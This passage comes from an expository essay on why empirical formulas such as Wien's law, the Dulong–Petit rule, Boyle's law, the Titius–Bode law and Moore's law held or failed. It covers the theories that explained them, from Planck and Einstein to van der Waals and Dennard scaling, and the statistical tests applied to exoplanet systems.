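| 1,000 | 132 | 132 | 132 |
| 1,500 | 196.8 | 147.5 | 200 |

On this scale, Wien's formula gives a reading of 194 at an infinite temperature. Rubens and Kurlbaum measured 194 at 1,474 °C.

Heinrich Rubens told Planck about these results during a visit on 7 October 1900, and Orozco (2020) writes that Planck had the new formula that evening. Planck had earlier said publicly that Wien's law must be true. In *On an Improvement of Wien's Equation for the Spectrum* (Planck, 1900), presented on 19 October, he admitted that he had begun to construct "completely arbitrary expressions" for the entropy of an oscillator, a vibrating charge that exchanges energy with the radiation.

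Let U be the oscillator's average energy. Wien's law makes the second derivative of the entropy proportional to 1/U. At long wavelengths the intensity rises in proportion to the temperature, which requires 1/U². Planck tried α/(U(β + U)), where α and β do not depend on U. When U is much smaller than β this is close to α/(βU), and when U is much larger it is close to α/U², so the expression joins the two cases. It leads to

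E = C · λ⁻⁵ / (e^(c₂/λT) − 1).

Planck's formula differs from Wien's only by the −1, which hardly matters when the exponential is large. Wien's formula is therefore within 1% of Planck's as long as λT is below about 3,100 micrometre-kelvins, which at 1,500 °C means wavelengths shorter than 1.8 micrometres. At 51.2 micrometres and the same temperature, with the same constants in both formulas, Wien's gives only 15% of the intensity that Planck's does.

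Planck could not yet explain his formula, and another by Lummer and Eugen Jahnke, with two extra fitted exponents, matched the data about as well above 0 °C. Rubens and Kurlbaum preferred Planck's because it was simpler. In December, Planck set out an interpretation in *The Energy Distribution Law*. An oscillator of frequency ν holds energy in units of hν, so its average energy is hν/(e^(hν/kT) − 1), where k is Boltzmann's constant and kT sets the typical energy of heat motion. Wien's formula holds when hν is much larger than kT.

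### The Dulong–Petit rule

In 1819 the French scientists Pierre-Louis Dulong and Alexis-Thérèse Petit reported that the heat needed to warm a gram of a solid element by one degree, multiplied by its atomic weight, is nearly the same for about a dozen elements, mostly metals. The product is roughly 6 calories per degree for each gram-atom (the atomic weight in grams). Chemists then used the rule to estimate the atomic weights of other elements. Lead needs about 0.031 calories per gram, so its atomic weight should be about 6/0.031, or 194. The true figure is 207, so the estimate is close enough to rule out half or double the true value.

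Diamond doesn't obey the Dulong–Petit rule. From its heat capacity at 33 °C, a chemist using the rule would calculate an atomic weight of 45 for carbon instead of 12. Physicists explained the rule by assuming that every atom vibrates about a fixed position and that energy is shared evenly among all the vibrations. The heat capacity should then be 5.94 calories in Einstein's units. But the theory gave this same number for every solid at every temperature, so it couldn't explain diamond's low value.

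Einstein (1907), in *Theory of Specific Heat*, applied Planck's average energy to the vibrating atoms. If they all vibrate at frequency ν, the heat capacity is

5.94 · x²eˣ/(eˣ − 1)², with x = hν/kT.

At high temperatures x is small and the expression approaches 5.94. At low temperatures most atoms cannot take up even one unit of energy, and the heat capacity falls towards zero. Einstein chose the frequency for diamond from a single measurement, at 331.3 K, which makes x equal to 1,325 divided by the temperature in kelvins. The last column below uses that value in his formula.

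| Temperature (K) | Measured | Dulong–Petit | Einstein's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222.4 | 0.76 | 5.94 | 0.55 |
| 262.4 | 1.15 | 5.94 | 0.98 |
| 413.0 | 2.66 | 5.94 | 2.69 |
| 520.0 | 3.63 | 5.94 | 3.55 |
| 879.7 | 5.29 | 5.94 | 4.93 |
| 1,258.0 | 5.51 | 5.94 | 5.42 |

The Dulong–Petit rule is accurate to about 10% once the temperature passes nine-tenths of hν/k, where ν is the frequency at which the atoms vibrate. This threshold is about 1,200 K for diamond. It is below 100 K for lead, whose heavy atoms vibrate slowly, so the rule works well for lead at room temperature. Einstein noted that all the elements with unusually low heat capacities have light atoms, which generally vibrate faster. Some solids absorb infrared light at the frequency of their vibrations, so their threshold can also be found without heating them. Einstein expected clear departures from the rule at ordinary temperatures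 in solids that absorb at wavelengths shorter than 48 micrometres.

At 222 K, Einstein's formula gives a heat capacity that is 28% too low, and the error grows at lower temperatures. Real atoms push on their neighbours and vibrate together at many frequencies, some low enough to take up energy even in the cold. Peter Debye included these vibrations in 1912. Einstein's simpler model still showed roughly where the Dulong–Petit law fails.

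### Boyle's law

In 1662 Robert Boyle trapped air in the short arm of a J-shaped glass tube and compressed it by pouring mercury into the long arm. At a pressure of 29.1 inches of mercury the air filled 48 divisions of the tube, and at 117.6 inches it filled 12. The products of pressure and volume are 1,398 and 1,411, which differ by 0.9%. According to Boyle's law, this product is constant at a fixed temperature.

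Boyle's highest pressure was only about four atmospheres. The table below shows the product of pressure and volume for nitrogen, the main component of air, at 0 °C and much higher pressures, with the product at one atmosphere set to 1.

| Pressure (atmospheres) | Measured | Boyle | Van der Waals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 400 | 1.26 | 1 | 1.30 |
| 1,000 | 2.06 | 1 | 2.41 |

The last column comes from an equation that the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals published in 1873:

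(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT,

where P is the pressure, V the volume of one mole of gas (a fixed number of molecules) and R the gas constant. Molecules take up space, so the room they can move in is V − b. They also attract one another, which holds back those about to hit the wall and lowers the pressure by a/V². The constants a and b differ from gas to gas.

At 100 atmospheres, the equation implies that the size of nitrogen's molecules alone would raise the pressure by about 21%, and that their attraction lowers it by about 27% of the ideal pressure. Boyle's law is nearly accurate there because these two large effects nearly cancel. At higher pressures the size of the molecules matters more, and by 1,000 atmospheres the gas takes up twice the volume that Boyle's law gives. Carbon dioxide at 0 °C is already a liquid at 50 atmospheres, where the product of its pressure and volume is only about a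 tenth of its original value.

When V is large, a/V² and b hardly matter, and the equation reduces to PV = RT, which is Boyle's law at a fixed temperature. At four atmospheres, the full equation predicts that nitrogen departs from Boyle's law by only about 0.4%, so Boyle could not have noticed the difference in measurements that varied by 0.9%.

The van der Waals equation is only moderately accurate at very high pressures, partly because b isn't constant. Van der Waals calculated that for carbon dioxide, b falls by about a third between gas and liquid. In his Nobel lecture, *The Equation of State for Gases and Liquids* (1910), he called this the weak point of his work and said the problem followed him even into his dreams.

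### What the explanations added

The old formulas survived as limiting cases because any later theory had to match the measurements they already fitted, so it had to give nearly the same numbers in that range. Balmer's formula survived more completely, as the n = 2 case of Bohr's.

The explanations also showed where the formulas would fail, which the original fits could not. Boyle's readings contain almost no information about the size of a molecule, and measurements on metals at room temperature don't show how cold a metal must be before the Dulong–Petit rule fails. Van der Waals and Einstein could estimate these limits because their theories included the molecules' volume and the atoms' frequency of vibration, respectively.

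The older theory of vibrating atoms accounted for the value 5.94 but did not show where the formula would fail. In October 1900, by contrast, Planck could have calculated where Wien's formula fails, using a formula he could not yet explain. The explanation he found in December was useful because it concerned the energy of anything that vibrates, so Einstein could extend it from the radiation in a heated cavity to the atoms in a diamond.

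## Why did the Titius–Bode law fail after its early successes?

The Titius–Bode law is a formula for the planets' distances from the Sun. It fitted the six planets that astronomers knew in the 1760s and later matched Uranus and the largest asteroid, but it put Neptune 29% too far out. Boyle's law and Wien's formula survived as limiting cases of better theories, but no later theory contains the Titius–Bode law. With distances in astronomical units, the law is

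r = 0.4 + 0.15 × 2ⁱ,

where i is 1 for Venus, 2 for the Earth and 3 for Mars. Jupiter is 5, which leaves an empty place at i = 4.

| Body | i | Formula (AU) | Actual (AU) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | −∞ | 0.4 | 0.39 | +3% |
| Venus | 1 | 0.7 | 0.72 | −3% |
| Earth | 2 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Mars | 3 | 1.6 | 1.52 | +5% |
| Ceres | 4 | 2.8 | 2.77 | +1% |
| Jupiter | 5 | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0% |
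| Saturn | 6 | 10.0 | 9.54 | +5% |
| Uranus | 7 | 19.6 | 19.19 | +2% |
| Neptune | 8 | 38.8 | 30.07 | +29% |
| Pluto | 9 | 77.2 | 39.48 | +96% |

Mercury should have i = 0, but that gives 0.55 AU, 42% too far. Setting i to minus infinity removes the second term and leaves 0.4 AU, which is Mercury's distance, rounded. The law has three adjustable numbers, a special rule for Mercury and an empty place in the sequence. With that much freedom, a good fit to six planets is weak evidence for it.

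### Uranus, Ceres and Neptune

Johann Daniel Titius put the rule into his 1766 German translation of a book by Charles Bonnet, and Johann Elert Bode made it well known from 1772. In 1781 William Herschel found Uranus during a survey of the stars, without using the law or looking for a planet. Its distance from the Sun was within 2% of the law's value for i = 7. This was a real success because the formula was fixed before anyone knew of the planet.

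The match persuaded astronomers to take the gap at i = 4 seriously, and in 1800 a group of them, nicknamed the celestial police, organized a search for a planet there. Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres from Palermo on 1 January 1801. Krommydas and Scardigli (2023), in *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems*, write that he found it by following the rule, but he was compiling a star catalogue and had not yet received the group's invitation.

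Ceres was at the predicted distance, but by 1807 members of the group had found three more bodies at similar distances. The formula allowed for one planet there, but astronomers found a belt of asteroids whose total mass is about 3% of the Moon's.

Le Verrier and Adams had too many unknowns when they searched for Neptune, the planet disturbing Uranus, so both began by assuming the distance the law suggests. This was about 38 AU, twice that of Uranus. Adams later reduced his estimate to about 37 AU and Le Verrier reduced his to about 36, but Neptune is at 30 AU. Le Verrier also calculated a mass about 36 times the Earth's, when Neptune's is 17 times, and an orbit much more elongated than Neptune's.

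Le Verrier's prediction still led observers to Neptune, because they needed only its direction. Neptune had pulled Uranus forwards until Uranus overtook it in about 1821, and had held it back afterwards. The date of that change shows roughly where Neptune was, even if the assumed distance is wrong, and a heavier planet further away can pull about as hard as a lighter, nearer one. *Exoplanet Predictions Based on the Generalised Titius-Bode Relation* (Bovaird and Lineweaver, 2013) credits the law with an important role in the discovery. The law supplied a poor first guess at Neptune's distance, but the predicted position came from Newton's theory.

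### Why two statisticians disagreed

Eight of the ten bodies in the table have distances within 5% of those the formula predicts. To judge how surprising this is, a statistician needs a null hypothesis, a description of how the distances would be distributed if the law were not real. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed distances if the law is real, divided by their probability under the null hypothesis.

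*Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws* (Hayes and Tremaine, 1997) describes how two statisticians reached very different likelihood ratios for the law. One of them, I. J. Good, assumed as his null hypothesis in 1969 that the logarithms of the planets' distances from the Sun are random and uniform, so that a planet is as likely to lie between 1 and 2 AU as between 10 and 20. He counted the asteroid belt as a planet, left out Mercury, Neptune and Pluto, and guessed that a factor of 5 was a fair penalty for the omissions. His ratio was between 300 and 700 in favour of the law.

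In 1971 Bradley Efron repeated the analysis with a different null hypothesis. From Venus to Neptune, each gap between neighbouring planets is wider, in AU, than the one before, and Efron assumed the distances were random apart from this. The ratio fell to 8:5, and he concluded there was no compelling evidence that the law was more than an artefact.

The planets had not moved, of course, and the law was the same. Efron's null made the observed distances much more probable because it spread its probability over far fewer arrangements. When Hayes and Tremaine drew nine planets at random in Good's way, only 0.4% of the systems had gaps that widened all the way out. A null hypothesis that allows only those systems makes each of them about 250 times as probable. (Efron worked with fewer planets, so his factor would have been different.)

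Neither null hypothesis realistically describes how planets would be spaced without the law. Good's allows two giant planets on almost the same orbit, where they would soon disturb each other badly, so it makes any orderly system look remarkable. Efron assumed widening gaps only because the law itself predicts them. Hayes and Tremaine object that this assumption has no physical basis, and in their simulations, at most 12% of the systems that met their spacing rules had widening gaps.

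### Random planetary systems

Hayes and Tremaine built their null hypothesis from physics. They drew nine distances at random between 0.2 and 50 AU, on Good's logarithmic scale, and discarded the whole set if any neighbours were too close together. They continued until they had 4,096 systems for each of nine spacing rules, the loosest of which allowed any spacing at all. Most of the rules used the Hill radius, roughly the distance within which a planet's gravity dominates over the Sun's. For a planet of mass M at distance r it is

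h = r · (M/3M☉)^(1/3),

where M☉ is the Sun's mass. This is about 0.01 AU for the Earth and 0.36 AU for Jupiter. The strictest rule kept neighbours at least eight times the sum of their Hill radii apart, and only about one draw in 2,820 passed.

None of these rules includes a formula for the distances, but they produce roughly geometric spacing anyway, because the Hill radius grows in proportion to r. Suppose that each planet keeps other planets out of a zone that extends a fraction V of its distance on either side. Two neighbours at r and r′ are as close as they can be when r(1 + V) = r′(1 − V), so

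r′/r = (1 + V)/(1 − V).

The minimum ratio between neighbouring planets' distances is the same for every pair. If V is 0.25, this minimum is 1.67, and planets packed as tightly as possible sit at 1, 1.67, 2.78 and 4.63 AU. If they are packed more loosely, the ratios vary, but none falls below the minimum.

They then fitted r = a + b·cⁱ to every random system and to the Solar System. When the random systems had no spacing rule, the Solar System's squared error was three to six times smaller than their average. With stricter rules, the errors were about equal. When no gap was allowed, between 15% and 70% of the random systems fitted better than the Solar System, depending on the rule and how many planets the fit could ignore.

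The result changed when the fits allowed the usual exceptions of one gap and up to three ignored planets. Each system then had 260 possible fits, and only the best for each number of exceptions counted. The Solar System's best fit leaves out Mercury, Neptune and Pluto and puts a gap between Mars and Jupiter. Its formula, 0.450 + 0.132 × 2.032ⁱ, is close to the original but has three fitted numbers for only six planets. The squared error was 10 to 30 times smaller than the average for random systems with the same exceptions. In the most favourable case, only about 4% of the random systems fitted better than the Solar System.

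Hayes and Tremaine argue that this comparison is unfair, because astronomers chose these exceptions over two centuries to make our system fit, and the random systems had to use the same ones. An astronomer in one of the random systems would have had different misfits to excuse, and might have allowed two gaps or treated a close pair of planets as one. Even with exceptions designed for our system, the likelihood ratio for the law was never more than about 5. Efron wrote that fitting a three-parameter curve to ten points with three exceptions takes a statistician to "the far edge of the known world".

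The simulations are crude in that they leave out how planets form, and a system that passes a spacing rule may not be stable for billions of years. Hayes and Tremaine expected that computing the orbits properly would make the surviving systems even more regular, but they did not test this.

The rough regularity of the planets' spacing accounts for both the law's early successes and its failure at Neptune. From Mercury to Uranus, counting Ceres, each body is between 1.4 and 2.0 times as far from the Sun as the one before. That pattern alone would put the next planet between 27 and 38 AU, and Neptune is at about 30 AU. Titius's formula predicted 38.8 AU because, far from the Sun, each of its distances is almost exactly twice the last. Newton's theory of gravity doesn't require this doubling. It determines a planet's period from its distance, but allows a planet to orbit at any distance.

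### Planets around other stars

For two centuries, astronomers could test the law only on the Sun's planets and the moons of the giant planets. NASA's Kepler space telescope then found planets around other stars by detecting transits, the slight dimming of a star when a planet passes in front of it. Transits reveal a planet's orbital period, so the tests use a generalized law for the period of the nth planet, Pₙ = P₀·αⁿ. By Kepler's third law, this is equivalent to a geometric progression of distances. Because both constants are fitted separately for each star, the generalized law is a much weaker claim than the original formula.

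Bovaird and Lineweaver applied the generalized law to 68 systems with at least four known planets. In 31 of them, the planets they examined were probably packed too tightly to leave room for another between them. Of these 31 systems, 26 fitted the law better than the Solar System does, three about as well and two worse. Hayes and Tremaine's explanation would predict this result.

For the other systems, Bovaird and Lineweaver took a poor fit as a sign of missing planets instead of as evidence against the law. They inserted hypothetical planets, chose the arrangement that most improved the fit per inserted planet, and also predicted one planet beyond the outermost known one in each system. This gave 141 predictions, with some systems receiving six extra planets. When they tested the method on the Solar System by removing every possible pair of planets in turn, it restored the complete system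 only 38% of the time.

Huang and Bakos (2014), in *Testing the Titius-Bode law predictions for Kepler multi-planet systems*, searched Kepler data for 97 planets predicted from the law in 56 systems. They found five candidates near the predicted periods and one unpredicted candidate, which made its system fit the law much worse. If the predictions were right, they expected about 15 detections, after allowing for planets the search would miss because their orbits are tilted out of the line of sight or because they are too small.

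If 15 is the correct expectation, the chance of finding five or fewer is about 0.3%. But the expected number depends on how common small planets are, which was poorly known. Under another plausible assumption, Huang and Bakos expected about 10, which raises the chance to about 7%. Their other evidence doesn't depend on this number. After the insertions, the ratios between neighbouring periods looked very different from those in systems that had needed no insertions, with too many close to 3:2.

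Bovaird, Lineweaver and Jacobsen (2014), in *Using the Inclinations of Kepler Systems to Prioritize New Titius-Bode-Based Exoplanet Predictions*, replied that five detections out of 97 was about the rate to expect. They estimated a rate of 2% to 11%, depending on the number of planets smaller than the Earth. They argued that because the law had led astronomers to the asteroids, there seems to be no lower limit on the size of the objects it can predict. That makes the predictions very hard to refute, since a missing planet may always be too small to see. They also increased the penalty for inserting planets, to avoid overfitting, and made 228 new predictions in 151 systems. For a shortlist of 77, they forecast a detection rate of about 15%, or roughly 12 planets, which observers can check.

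Lara, Cordero-Tercero and Allen (2020), in *The reliability of the Titius-Bode relation and its implications for the search*, reached a more favourable view by testing the law with hindcasts, which are forecasts that use only the data available at an earlier date. They took 27 systems with at least five planets, fitted the law to the first four discovered in each, and checked whether it gave the periods of the others. Like Titius, they allowed empty places. The method succeeded in 21 systems, or 78%, compared with 26% for one set of randomly generated systems.

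A prediction counted as a success if its error was below 32%. This limit is loose, since a predicted period of 10 days passes if the real one is anywhere between 7.6 and 14.7 days. If a system's predicted periods are less than a factor of 1.94 apart, these ranges overlap, and every possible period is within 32% of a predicted one. That is true of 18 of the 21 successes. In the median successful system, neighbouring predicted periods are a factor of 1.56 apart, so a planet with a random period would miss the nearest by about 11% on average, compared with the average error of 9.8% that Lara and colleagues report.

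Success wasn't guaranteed, because the nearest place might already contain a known planet, and the empty places had to stay the same as more planets were added to the fit. The comparison with random systems is therefore better evidence than the 78% itself. But Lara and colleagues drew the random systems' periods independently, without a spacing rule, so some of those systems could not survive. The difference between real and random systems supports their conclusion that planets affect each other's positions, though it is much weaker support for using the law to find planets.

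The same problem affects the largest recent test. Krommydas and Scardigli fitted the generalized law to 32 systems with at least five planets, including ours, and 25 had an R² of at least 0.95. The real systems averaged 0.966, but random systems, again generated with no spacing rule, averaged 0.905. A high R² means little here because the planets are listed in order, so their periods always rise, and a straight line usually fits the logarithms of a rising series well. The Solar System has an R² of 0.993 even though the fitted formula puts Mars 20% too far from the Sun and Uranus 18% too close.

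Krommydas and Scardigli also added one hypothetical planet to each of the seven worst-fitting systems, which raised every R² above 0.95. They published the seven planets' predicted orbital periods for observers to test, but noted that some of these orbits might contain asteroid belts or dust clouds instead. *Applying Titius-Bode's Law on Exoplanetry Systems* (2016) covers 43 systems and also reports support for the law, after rescaling it for each system.

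### Too many mechanisms

Researchers have proposed several kinds of explanation for the law. Krommydas and Scardigli list theories based on the cloud of gas and dust from which the planets formed, on gravitation, and on equations like Schrödinger's, including one that Scardigli published in 2007. Other theories start from instabilities in the disk around the young Sun, or from resonances, in which neighbouring planets' orbital periods are close to a simple ratio such as 5:2. Hayes and Tremaine found none of the physical mechanisms they reviewed entirely convincing.

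These mechanisms can't all be the main cause, so most of the theorists who derived the law must have derived it from the wrong one. This was easy to do because many processes produce a rough geometric progression. François Graner and Bérengère Dubrulle pointed out in 1994 that if nothing in the disk singles out a particular distance, the spacing can depend only on ratios, and a geometric progression results whatever the details. Many wrong models would therefore reproduce the progression too. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Otto Schmidt and Hannes Alfvén published their theories in the 1940s and 1950s, about a century after the discovery of Neptune had shown that the original formula was wrong.

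## Why did Moore's law hold for so long, and in what sense has it ended?

Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's computing. In 2024 Nvidia's Blackwell processor had 104 billion on each of its two dies, the separate pieces of silicon inside the package. That is about 25 doublings in 52 years, in line with the two-year doubling of Moore's law. Chip companies knew about Moore's law and planned around it, whereas the planets' orbits don't depend on what astronomers believe about the Titius–Bode law. People also use the name "Moore's law" for trends in cost, clock speed and computing per dollar, and these did not all slow at the same time.

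### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, based his prediction on cost in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but it also raises the chance that a defect ruins the chip. At any given time, the cost per component is therefore lowest at a particular number of components. Moore put this number at 50 in 1965 and wrote that it had roughly doubled every year. He saw no reason for that rate to change for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

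Mollick (2006) notes in *Establishing Moore's Law* that Moore's graph had only five points, the last for a product Fairchild had not yet released. The first was a single transistor from 1959, and doubling 1 sixteen times gives 65,536.

In 1975 the most complex chip on Moore's updated graph was a memory with about 32,000 components, half the number he had forecast. In an interview quoted in the Computer History Museum's *The 40th Anniversary of Moore's Law with Gordon Moore and Carver Mead*, he said there had been nine doublings instead of ten. The forecast was good for one based on a line through five points, but the graph made progress look smoother than it was. It showed no chips between 1965 and 1968, because Moore could find hardly any products close to the limit of what factories could make. Mollick points out that the chips of those years would have fallen below the line.

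*Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) divides the growth in components per chip since 1959 into three factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed about 32 times as many components into each unit of area. Together these explain a 640-fold increase, but annual doubling required about 65,000-fold. Moore attributed the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant wasting less space. The memory chip of 1975 had almost no wasted space left, and Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He forecast that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by about 1980.

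This was a partial mechanism, more accurate than the forecast he based on it. A 640-fold increase over 16 years is a doubling every 1.7 years, so the calculation implied that growth would slow to that rate as soon as cleverness could contribute no more. Moore allowed five more years of annual doubling because he knew that Intel was developing larger memories of the same type. But stray radiation from the packaging corrupted the data in them, Intel never sold them, and growth slowed at once. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995), he wrote that he should have trusted the calculation, which matched the next 20 years more closely than his forecast of a doubling every two years.

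Mollick argues that people remember Moore's law as a single accurate law because they forget these revisions. In his own fit to 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, transistors per square millimetre doubled every 26 months. The popular figure is 18 months, and nobody he asked could tell him where it came from. Over 20 years, doubling every 12 months gives about a million-fold growth, every 18 months about 10,000-fold, every 24 months about 1,000-fold and every 26 months about 600-fold.

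### Dennard scaling and the leakage current

Moore had also written in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit of area. The rules that explain this are now known as Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked them out in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* for the type of transistor used in nearly all modern chips. In this transistor, a voltage on an electrode called the gate turns a current on or off, and a thin insulating layer separates the gate from the silicon that carries the current.

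Suppose engineers divide the voltages and every dimension, including the thickness of the insulator, by κ, and multiply the concentration of impurities added to the silicon by κ.

1. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and the electrons move at the same speed as before.
2. The current I falls by a factor of κ.
3. The capacitance C, which determines how much charge must move to switch the transistor, is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. Area falls by κ² and thickness by κ, so C falls by κ.
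4. The time to switch is VC/I, where V is the voltage. All three quantities fall by κ, so the transistor switches κ times faster.
5. The power each transistor uses is VI, which falls by κ².
6. The area of each transistor also falls by κ², so the power per unit of area does not change.

With κ = 1.4, twice as many transistors fit on a chip, each runs 1.4 times faster, and the chip gives off no more heat. Dennard and colleagues tested the rules by building transistors with insulators 1,000 and 200 ångströms thick (κ = 5). When they rescaled the measured currents and voltages by five, the current-voltage curves of the two sizes were very similar.

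They also found that the rate at which leakage current falls with gate voltage does not follow the rules. A transistor is supposed to be off when its gate voltage is below a certain threshold, but a little current still leaks through. This leakage falls exponentially as the voltage drops further below the threshold, at a rate that depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size. At room temperature, each tenfold reduction requires lowering the voltage by at least 0.06 volts, and in practice often closer to 0.1. Dennard and colleagues considered cooling the chip in proportion, which for κ = 5 would mean running it at about −210 °C, but this would have disrupted the other rules. They concluded that engineers would have to accept the problem.

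The numbers in their paper are enough to estimate where the trouble would start. Their one-micrometre transistor had a threshold of 0.4 volts. Its current fell tenfold for every 0.1 volts the gate dropped below that threshold, so turning the gate fully off cut the current 10,000-fold. Shrinking the transistor fivefold, to 0.2 micrometres, would lower the threshold to 0.08 volts, and turning the gate off would cut the current only about sixfold. Engineers could delay this by lowering the threshold more slowly than the rules required, but the limit came from the physics of heat. The forum comment *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* points out that the industry knew of the limit long before it became critical but was much less certain whether anyone would find a way around it.

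Chipmakers never followed Dennard's rules exactly. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues wrote in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005) that the supply voltage stayed at 5 volts through four generations of chips, until the mid-1990s. It then fell in proportion to feature size, to about 1.3 volts at 130 nanometres, and after that it fell slowly, if at all. Designers had also roughly doubled clock speeds each generation, a faster increase than the transistors alone allowed. Dennard's rules would have kept power per unit of area constant, but it had risen 30-fold. By the time the voltage stopped falling, there was little room for chips to produce more heat.

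If the voltage is fixed and κ is 1.4, the energy of each switching operation (proportional to CV²) falls by a factor of only 1.4, instead of 1.4³ (about 2.7). Twice as many transistors at the same clock speed then produce 1.4 times as much heat per unit of area, and twice as much if they also run 1.4 times faster. Dennard (2006) described the change at 90 nanometres, where supply voltages were 1 to 1.2 volts and leakage power, which the old rules had treated as insignificant, had become significant.

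Current also leaked through the insulator when it became too thin. The Shape of Code's blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the limit at about seven atoms thick. In 2007 manufacturers switched to a hafnium-based insulator, which could be thicker and still do the same job. This let them keep making transistors smaller, though not much faster.

### Which trends slowed, and when

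The table shows the four quantities separately. It gives the highest clock speeds of Intel's desktop processors and the transistor counts of Nvidia's largest dies.

| Quantity | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 66 MHz to 3.8 GHz, 1993–2004 | 3.8 to 6.2 GHz, 2004–2024 |
| Transistors per die | 3 to 54 billion, 2010–2020 | 54 to 104 billion, 2020–2024 |
| Cost of a fixed number of transistors | 5.4 times lower with the process of 2011 than with that of 2004 | 1.9 times lower with the process of 2020 than with that of 2011 |
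| Computing per dollar | Doubling about every 1.5 years, 1975–2009 | Doubling about every 2.5 years, 2006–2021 |

Clock speed changed most abruptly. It doubled every two years until 2004 and has risen by only about 60% since, to a peak of 6.2 GHz that a processor reaches only briefly. Had the old trend continued, desktop processors would have reached about 3,900 GHz by 2024.

Transistors per die doubled every 2.4 years in the 2010s and then took about four years. Two of Moore's three factors have little left to give. Nvidia's largest dies measure more than 800 square millimetres, and the machines that print the patterns can expose only 858 at a time. Finer lines still help, but less than before. A memory cell takes up 0.021 square micrometres in the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's 5-nanometre process of 2020, and exactly the same in its enhanced 3-nanometre process of 2023. For a typical mix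 of circuits, TSMC advertises only about 15% more transistors per unit of area in its 2-nanometre process, which went into production in late 2025. (The names of these processes no longer correspond to any dimension on the chip.)

Companies have responded by putting several dies in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell has 208 billion transistors across its two dies, and its Rubin, from 2026, has 336 billion. The number of transistors per package has doubled about every 2.3 years since 2020. Whether Moore's law appears to have ended therefore depends on whether one counts transistors per die or per package.

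Moore began with the cost of transistors. By his 1995 estimate, the price of a transistor had fallen about ten-million-fold since 1960, halving every 18 months. The cost figures in the table come from Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University, who in 2020 compared the cost of making the same large processor with older and newer processes. They estimated $233 with the 7-nanometre process of 2018 and $238 with the 5-nanometre process, so the newest transistors were no longer the cheapest. Intel's *Press Kit* still defines the law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost", and in that sense it ended earlier than the transistor counts suggest.

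The doubling times of 1.5 and 2.5 years for computing per dollar are not strictly comparable. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* gives the 1.5-year figure for the computing capacity of personal computers, which can stand in for computing per dollar only because the computers did not become more expensive over those years. The 2.5-year figure is for graphics processors and comes from a 2022 analysis by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch. Computing per dollar can keep rising after transistors stop getting cheaper, because designers can arrange the transistors to suit a particular kind of calculation.

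These differences explain some of the public arguments. In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Moore's law was dead, and Intel's Pat Gelsinger said that it was alive. They could both have been right, because Huang was talking about performance for a given cost and Gelsinger about how many transistors a package could hold.

### Was the law a self-fulfilling prophecy?

In the 1990s the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, proposed that steady technological trends persist partly because engineers expect them to. His detailed example is the speed of supercomputers, which people in the industry expected to rise tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA 10 told MacKenzie he had decided that it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. Faster chips would make it four times as fast, so he used enough processors in parallel to supply the remaining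 factor of 2.5. Designers also avoided exceeding the expected rate, because a faster machine would have cost more and been more likely to fail. MacKenzie did not claim that every prediction comes true because people believe it, and he complained that nobody had studied what caused Moore's law.

Mollick found a mechanism in the market for memory chips. In the 64K generation, around 1980, most American firms tried to get ahead by adding techniques they would need for the next generation, and this delayed them. Japanese firms upgraded their existing designs, reached the market almost two years earlier and took most of it. After that, a company that fell behind the expected pace lost sales to its rivals, and one that tried to exceed it risked a delay that would also lose sales. Later the industry published roadmaps showing equipment and materials makers what chipmakers would need, and when. In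 2002 Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, called the law "a fundamental expectation that everybody at Intel buys into" (reprinted in the Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law@50*). Moore agreed that it had become more or less self-fulfilling, according to Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

This account can't explain the first ten years. Moore told Mollick that even in 1975 he didn't think anybody was planning a business around his forecast, and by then the number of components had already doubled nine times in a decade.

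Clock speed is a better test, because the same companies shared a target for it too. The industry's 2001 roadmap projected clock speeds of about 11.5 GHz for 2010 and almost 29 GHz for 2016. Desktop processors were still below 4 GHz in 2010. Companies had believed in the clock-speed trend, competed over it and published a schedule for it, much as they had for transistor counts, but only clock speed had run into a limit that engineers could not get around.

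A shared target probably affected the pace. It may explain why the doubling time was so steady, and why firms did not race ahead or wait for each other. But a target works only while someone can afford a way to reach it. Mollick's evidence also covers only one market in one period, and we can't know how much slower the industry would have moved without Moore's graph.

### The growing effort behind a steady trend

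The research effort needed to sustain Moore's law kept rising. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats a technology's growth rate as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. It estimates that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If the growth rate stayed about the same while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, their productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), reporting on an earlier version of the paper, gives the decline as about 6.8% a year, which halves productivity roughly every ten years.

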